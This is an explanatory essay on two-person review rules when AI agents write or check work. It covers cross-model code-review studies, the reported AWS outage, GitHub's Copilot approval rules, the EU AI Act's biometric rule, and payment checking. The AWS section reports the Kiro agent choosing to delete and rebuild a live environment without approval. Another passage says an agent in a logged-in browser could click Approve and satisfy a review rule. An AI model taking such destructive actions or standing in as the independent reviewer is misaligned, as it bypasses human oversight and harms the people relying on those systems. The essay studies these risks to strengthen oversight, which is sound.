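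In a smaller study, switching to a different reviewer helped only one of the two models tested. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then had each model review and, if necessary, rewrite its own solutions and the other's. Of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty solutions, 12 remained faulty after it reviewed its own work, compared with 7 after Claude reviewed it. Claude wrote 10 faulty solutions, and 7 remained faulty whichever model reviewed them. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's correct solutions, which is a good reason to let a reviewing model object to a change but not rewrite it.

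In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The study was small, and Song had to discard some records because their origin was uncertain.

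Agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study did better when they received information from outside. Each agent was given a chain of 20 requests, each building on the last, and agents working alone completed 51% of the chains. This rose to 59% when an agent that failed a hidden test was told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair its work. In a further test with two models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. A phone call to the supplier is the equivalent for a payment, because it provides a fact that neither party could get from the screen.

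### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

Software teams enforce a two-person rule with an Approve button. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and the system keeps it out of the main code until enough colleagues approve it. Companies often require a similar approval before anyone alters a live system. With coding agents, it is unclear who counts as the second person.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed employees. Engineers had let Kiro make changes without supervision, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and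 nobody else had to approve the change. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the newspaper this and a second outage were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". A spokesperson adds in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

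Amazon and Gizmodo agree that the agent could do more than it should have been able to, but they differ over what to call the result. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same system. Gizmodo's reply that no engineer did is also fair, since an experienced engineer would presumably hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a small problem.

Amazon's explanation is a strong argument for second approvals. If anyone with that role could take down a service, with or without AI, someone else should have had to agree first. The Decoder reports that AWS made peer review mandatory after the incident, so it seems to have reached the same conclusion. Kiro's default prompt would not have been a substitute, because the engineer who gave Kiro the task would normally also answer the prompt.

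The term "user error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. One employee may have started Kiro and another may have set up the role, and managers decided that such changes needed no review. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro. A company that pushes its engineers to use an agent should accept most of the blame when its own access rules let the agent delete a live system.

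### GitHub's rule for the person who assigns the task

GitHub, which hosts code for many companies, has a coding agent called Copilot that can write a change and submit it as a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer's approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the number of approvals the repository requires, and another reviewer must approve it. GitHub elsewhere describes the rule as applying to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. That person can still click Approve, but the approval isn't counted. *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, from GitHub's owner Microsoft, explains that this "ensures an independent review before merge".

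The rule treats the agent and the person who gave it the task as one party. Without it, a developer could tell Copilot what to write, approve the result, and satisfy a two-person rule alone, because the agent would be recorded as the other person. Banks should likewise prevent a clerk from approving, as the checker, a payment that the clerk's own agent prepared.

GitHub cannot easily stop an agent from satisfying the rule. If the second reviewer lets an agent work in a logged-in browser, the agent can open the pull request and click Approve, and GitHub will record that a colleague reviewed the code.

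GitHub has since allowed AI approvals openly. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, announced a public preview in which Copilot's approval can count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for an organisation or one repository and limit it to certain files. If a developer adds to the change after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would.

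In a repository that requires one approval, a developer's change could now go live without anyone else reading it. The announcement does not specify whether Copilot may approve a change it wrote. If so, the person who assigned the task could be the only human involved, which the older rule prevents. Administrators can avoid this by requiring two approvals wherever Copilot's counts as one, or by limiting Copilot to low-risk files such as documentation.

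An administrator who turns the feature on also takes on some responsibility. Asking Copilot why it approved a bad change isn't useful, but people can ask the administrator why an AI review was considered sufficient for that file.

### The European rule on two natural persons

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act expressly requires human review of matches from remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU lawmakers have postponed this requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

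"Natural persons" means that neither reviewer can be software or a company. The word "separately" is just as important, because two people who confer, or who see each other's answers, may provide only one opinion between them. But even separate reviewers may look at the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested face. If the suspect closely resembles an innocent person, both are likely to make the same mistake, and they may trust the match more because a computer proposed it.

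Although the Act does not require it, an organisation could reduce this risk by showing each reviewer several similar faces without marking the one the system chose. A reviewer who picks a different face, or none, provides evidence against the match.

EU or national law may also exempt systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement if it treats the requirement as disproportionate. A wrong match can do the most harm in these areas, since it could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The exemption might be justified in an emergency, but a second check takes very little time compared with holding the wrong person overnight.

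### Whether an AI should be one of the two

Speed and cost are good arguments for AI reviewers. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, having Claude review GPT-5.5's solutions added about 25 cents and 74 seconds per problem. A busy colleague might take a day to respond, and might then approve the change without reading it. An AI reviewer is also as attentive on its hundredth review as on its first, which was not true of Anthropic's human testers.

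AI reviewers also find errors that people overlook. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people. The models also reported nonexistent bugs, but a person working with a model reported fewer of these than a model alone. This is some evidence for having people and models review code together.

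A current model with the manual and Citibank's payment screen would probably have detected that two of the three fields were empty. It could compare every entry with the manual, which people rarely do when they think they know the procedure. With only the screen and the team's instruction to send the principal to the wash account, it might have treated the field marked PRINCIPAL as enough, as the team did.

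The strongest objection is that the two-person rule also exists to prevent theft, and an accurate checker does little to prevent that. A dishonest clerk who can choose the checking agent, write its instructions or change its settings no longer needs an accomplice. Two agents run by one employee should therefore count as one party, even if they use different models. A company that uses an AI checker should have it controlled by someone who can't create payments.

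For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, it is better to add an AI check to the second person's review than to replace that review. Suppose an agent prepares 100 faulty payments, and a checking model catches half of them. If nobody else looks, the company sends 50. If a manager carefully reviews the remaining 50 and misses 10% of them, the company sends 5.

But the manager may read less carefully knowing that a model has already checked everything. If the manager's miss rate rises to 60%, the company sends 30 faulty payments, compared with the 10 it would have sent if the same manager had worked carefully without the AI check.

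Companies can guard against this by controlling what the manager sees. The checking model should show the manager only specific objections, such as "this account number differs from the one on file", and never a reassuring green tick. The company should also regularly plant a few faulty payments among the ones the model has passed. If the manager stops catching them, the company learns from a test, rather than from a $900 million transfer, that the second approval no longer works.
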